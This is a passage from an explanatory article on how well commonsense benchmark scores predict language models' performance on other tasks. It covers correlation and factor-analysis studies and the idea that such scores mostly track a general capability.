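| TRIP | Whether events are physically plausible, given what happened before | about 100 |
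| TimeDial | Which expression of time fits a conversation | 60 |

In a typical false-belief story, someone moves a bar of chocolate while its owner is out of the room. To say where the owner will look for it, a model has to track what the owner knows as well as where the chocolate is.

### Three ways to measure prediction

The simplest method is rank correlation. The researchers rank the models on a benchmark, rank them again on one of the eight tasks, and compare the two orders:

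ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on HellaSwag and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on TRIP, four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. ρ is 1 when both tests give the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

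A high rank correlation may only mean that larger models do better at everything. Partial correlation tries to remove such effects:

1. Use each model's size, family and control scores to predict its rank on the benchmark.
2. Predict its rank on the other task in the same way.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual rank.
4. Correlate the two sets of differences.

If a model does better on HellaSwag than expected from its size, family and control scores, does it also do better than expected on TRIP?

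The third method imitates a practical situation, in which someone knows a new model's benchmark scores and wants to predict how it will do at something else. The researchers fitted an equation to five of the families and used it to predict the scores of every model in the sixth. They repeated this until each family had been the unseen one, and measured the accuracy of the predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

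An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average for every model, and a negative value means it is worse than that. The researchers calculated R² first with size and control scores alone, then with commonsense scores added.

### Which tasks the scores predicted

Commonsense scores correlated most clearly with performance on False Beliefs and TRIP. They also correlated with accuracy on SARC7, but less consistently with a second measure that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. No positive correlation remained for CEI, Presupposition, TimeDial or Indirect Requests after correcting for the large number of comparisons. On Implicature, models with higher commonsense scores tended to do worse by the second measure.

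Averaged over the eight tasks, the rank correlations for accuracy were between 0.25 and 0.38. A model's rank on a task differed from its rank on a benchmark by an average of 5.7 to 6.3 places, depending on the benchmark. A random ranking of the 23 models would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks predicted the task rankings only slightly better than chance. Typically, about one of a benchmark's top three models was also in the top three on a given task. These averages combine a few tasks that the benchmarks predicted well with several that they did not.

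None of the partial correlations were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is only weak evidence that no relationship exists, because with 23 models and controls for size, family and other scores, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before that correction. The estimated partial correlation between HellaSwag and TRIP was still large. Gevers and Daelemans acknowledge that the small number of models limits this analysis.

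Commonsense scores did help to predict results for unseen families on some tasks. The table gives R² for accuracy on the two clearest cases:

| Task | Size and control scores only | With commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

R² with commonsense scores reached 0.24 for Presupposition. For Implicature, Indirect Requests and TimeDial, it was above zero on only one of the two measures, and for CEI and SARC7 it was always negative. The figures with commonsense scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three equations, one using the original benchmarks, one using the revised benchmarks and one using both.

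Overall, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks on the same subject than with tasks on different subjects. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, it should predict social tasks best, and PIQA should likewise predict physical tasks best. Physical plausibility came closest to this pattern, but not consistently.

### Repaired benchmarks predicted no better

For HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA, the study found no reliable difference in how well the original and revised versions predicted the eight tasks. This is not very surprising, because the revisions hardly changed the order of the models, and two tests that produce the same order must predict a third equally well.

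The exception was WinoGrande, which had a rank correlation of 0.883 with False Beliefs, compared with only 0.351 for WinoWhat. In this comparison, WinoGrande scores were a much better predictor of how models ranked on False Beliefs, even though they are higher than WinoWhat scores and supposedly inflated.

Sampling error in WinoWhat can't explain much of this gap. With about 1,000 questions, its scores have a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, which is small compared with their range of 53% to 70% in the earlier study of ten models. More likely, the rewording introduced something unrelated to common sense, such as a preference for certain names. But this gap was the most striking of 32 comparisons between an original and a revised benchmark, so it probably overstates the typical difference.

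### Limits of the study

Several of the eight tasks have very few items. At 50% accuracy, a score on CEI's 31 items has a standard error of nine percentage points, and a score on TimeDial or Indirect Requests has a standard error of more than six. Random error this large makes real relationships harder to detect. If half of the variation in a task's scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57.

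Small size does not fully explain the differences, because the benchmarks predicted Presupposition and Implicature less well than TRIP, even though both have more items. The scoring may also have contributed. Gevers and Daelemans used log-likelihoods throughout, which kept the conditions uniform and avoided problems with prompts and answer formats. But the same few answers recur in CEI, SARC7, Presupposition and Implicature, so for these tasks they subtracted each answer's log-probability when the model saw "N/A" instead of the question. They scored the other four tasks without this adjustment. Two of those four have only about 60 items each, and the other two are False Beliefs and TRIP, which the benchmarks predicted best. This may be partly because they were the only reasonably large tasks scored in the same way as the benchmarks.

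Gevers and Daelemans suggest a different reason, which is that False Beliefs and TRIP are closer to the benchmarks in content and form. In both, the model chooses the option that fits a character's beliefs or a sequence of physical events, while implicatures and indirect requests depend more on a speaker's intentions. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. All eight tasks are also multiple-choice tests, so even a strong correlation would not show that a benchmark predicts how well a model gives advice or follows a recipe.

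Nine of the study's 23 models are Pythia and OPT models from 2022 and 2023 without instruction tuning, and the other 14 are instruction-tuned models from 2024. A correlation across all 23 may largely reflect the difference between these groups. The study also includes no leading model of 2026, so it can't show whether a rise from 93% to 96% on HellaSwag predicts better performance on other tasks. Leading models score so high on HellaSwag that their scores vary little, and correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores does.

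### What commonsense tests share with other tests

A benchmark's subject is only weakly linked to what its scores predict, which suggests that commonsense scores mostly track general capability, the part of a model's performance that rises and falls together across many unrelated tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models from a public leaderboard on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with an average of usually 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human mental abilities.

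Kearns explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that two tests of the same ability should agree strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Without the second pattern, the agreement between the two tests could mean only that good models do well on tests in general.

The table shows how HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlated with each other and with some of the other tests in Ilić and Gignac's data:

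| Compared with | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| The other commonsense test | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ethics, law and philosophy | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Health | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Miscellaneous knowledge | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| School word problems | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Four other mathematics tests | 0.37–0.61 | 0.47–0.73 |

Scores on the two commonsense tests correlate very closely, even though Ilić and Gignac had expected one to measure reasoning and the other reading. But WinoGrande scores also correlate at 0.90 with scores on health questions, which need specialist knowledge. Commonsense scores are clearly distinct from mathematics scores but only slightly distinct from general knowledge scores.

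This also weakens the case that commonsense scores added distinct predictive information in the 23-model study. That study controlled for grammar, hard science and mathematics, but mathematics was the subject least related to commonsense scores in this larger sample. Questions about health or history would have been a stricter control. Including a good measure of general knowledge in the equation might shrink the improvement that commonsense scores made in predicting False Beliefs and TRIP.

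The correlations of 0.8 and above call for some caution because, judging from the spread of scores, many of the 591 models were either weak at nearly everything or fairly good at nearly everything. That mix produces high correlations across the whole sample, but they are little help in comparing two strong models. Many models on the leaderboard were also variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those that looked too similar, and they got much the same results with looser limits on similarity.

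### A general factor

Ilić and Gignac summarized the correlations with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for many scores. In simplified form, their model was:

test score = a × general capability + b × knowledge and reading + error

The weights *a* and *b*, called loadings, differ from test to test, and *b* is zero for some tests. If the scores and factors are on a standard scale, the square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. The general factor accounted for an average of 65.6% of the variation in each of the 12 tests.

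Ilić and Gignac first tried a model with four separate abilities, but it did not produce a usable solution. Their two-factor model fitted only after they allowed an extra connection between HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so the two tests share something beyond the general factor. This might be common sense or the tests' format, since in both, the task is to choose the words that best fit an everyday text.

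They compare the general factor to general intelligence in people but leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned achievement. Kearns, who also worked on the review by Bean and colleagues, suggests that the factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Psychologists' methods don't adjust for size because people don't differ in parameter count as models do.

Kearns analyzed 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that includes detecting sarcasm, following shuffled objects and judging causes. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then built size into the analysis and converted each score as follows:

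converted score = log((score − chance level) / (1 − score))

This spreads out scores near chance and near 100%. The dominant factor then split into parts of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a general factor.

The results only partly support that conclusion. When Kearns used the converted scores but left out size, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into parts of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion seems to have caused the split rather than the information about size. Size also explained less than half of the differences between models on the original factor. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

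In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Kearns predicted the top fifth of scores on each task from the models' results on the other 18 tasks. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. A model's other scores evidently contain a lot of information that its size does not. Some of this information probably reflects better data and training, which often let newer models outperform older ones of the same size.

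The second of Kearns's new factors was strongest on tasks about sarcasm, humor and causes. This factor is the closest thing in these studies to a separate commonsense ability, but Kearns interpreted the factors only after seeing which tasks belonged to them. The data also come from a single benchmark, in multiple-choice form.

### Real progress that isn't specific to common sense

If general capability drives most of a commonsense score, a higher score can be a sign of real progress without showing that common sense in particular has improved. Suppose three new models all score ten points higher than an old one on the same commonsense benchmark (the numbers are invented):

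| | Commonsense benchmark | Another commonsense test | Health questions | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 75% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Model A | 85% | 80% | 72% | 88% |
| Model B | 85% | 80% | 61% | 80% |
| Model C | 85% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

Model A has improved at everything. Its commonsense gain is real, and it will probably be more useful, but someone who saw only its health score could have predicted much of that gain. Model B has improved on both commonsense tests and hardly at all elsewhere, which would be good evidence of progress in common sense specifically. Model C has improved on a single benchmark, which suggests contamination or practice with that benchmark's format. Readers who see only the first column can't tell the three models apart.

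Model A's common sense may well have improved too. Knowing more about how people and objects behave would help with both health questions and everyday stories, so common sense could be part of what makes a model generally capable. The correlations can't rule this out, because they show only that the scores rise together. Whether common sense itself improved may hardly matter to someone choosing a model for varied everyday work. It matters more to someone claiming that a new training method has solved a problem with common sense, or predicting that a model will handle one particular kind of unstated fact.

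A larger version of the 23-model study could help settle how much of a commonsense score is specific to common sense. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would take more than 90 reasonably independent models, even for a single pair of tests. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, though many are closely related. The study would also need ordinary knowledge questions among its controls and several hundred items in each outside task.
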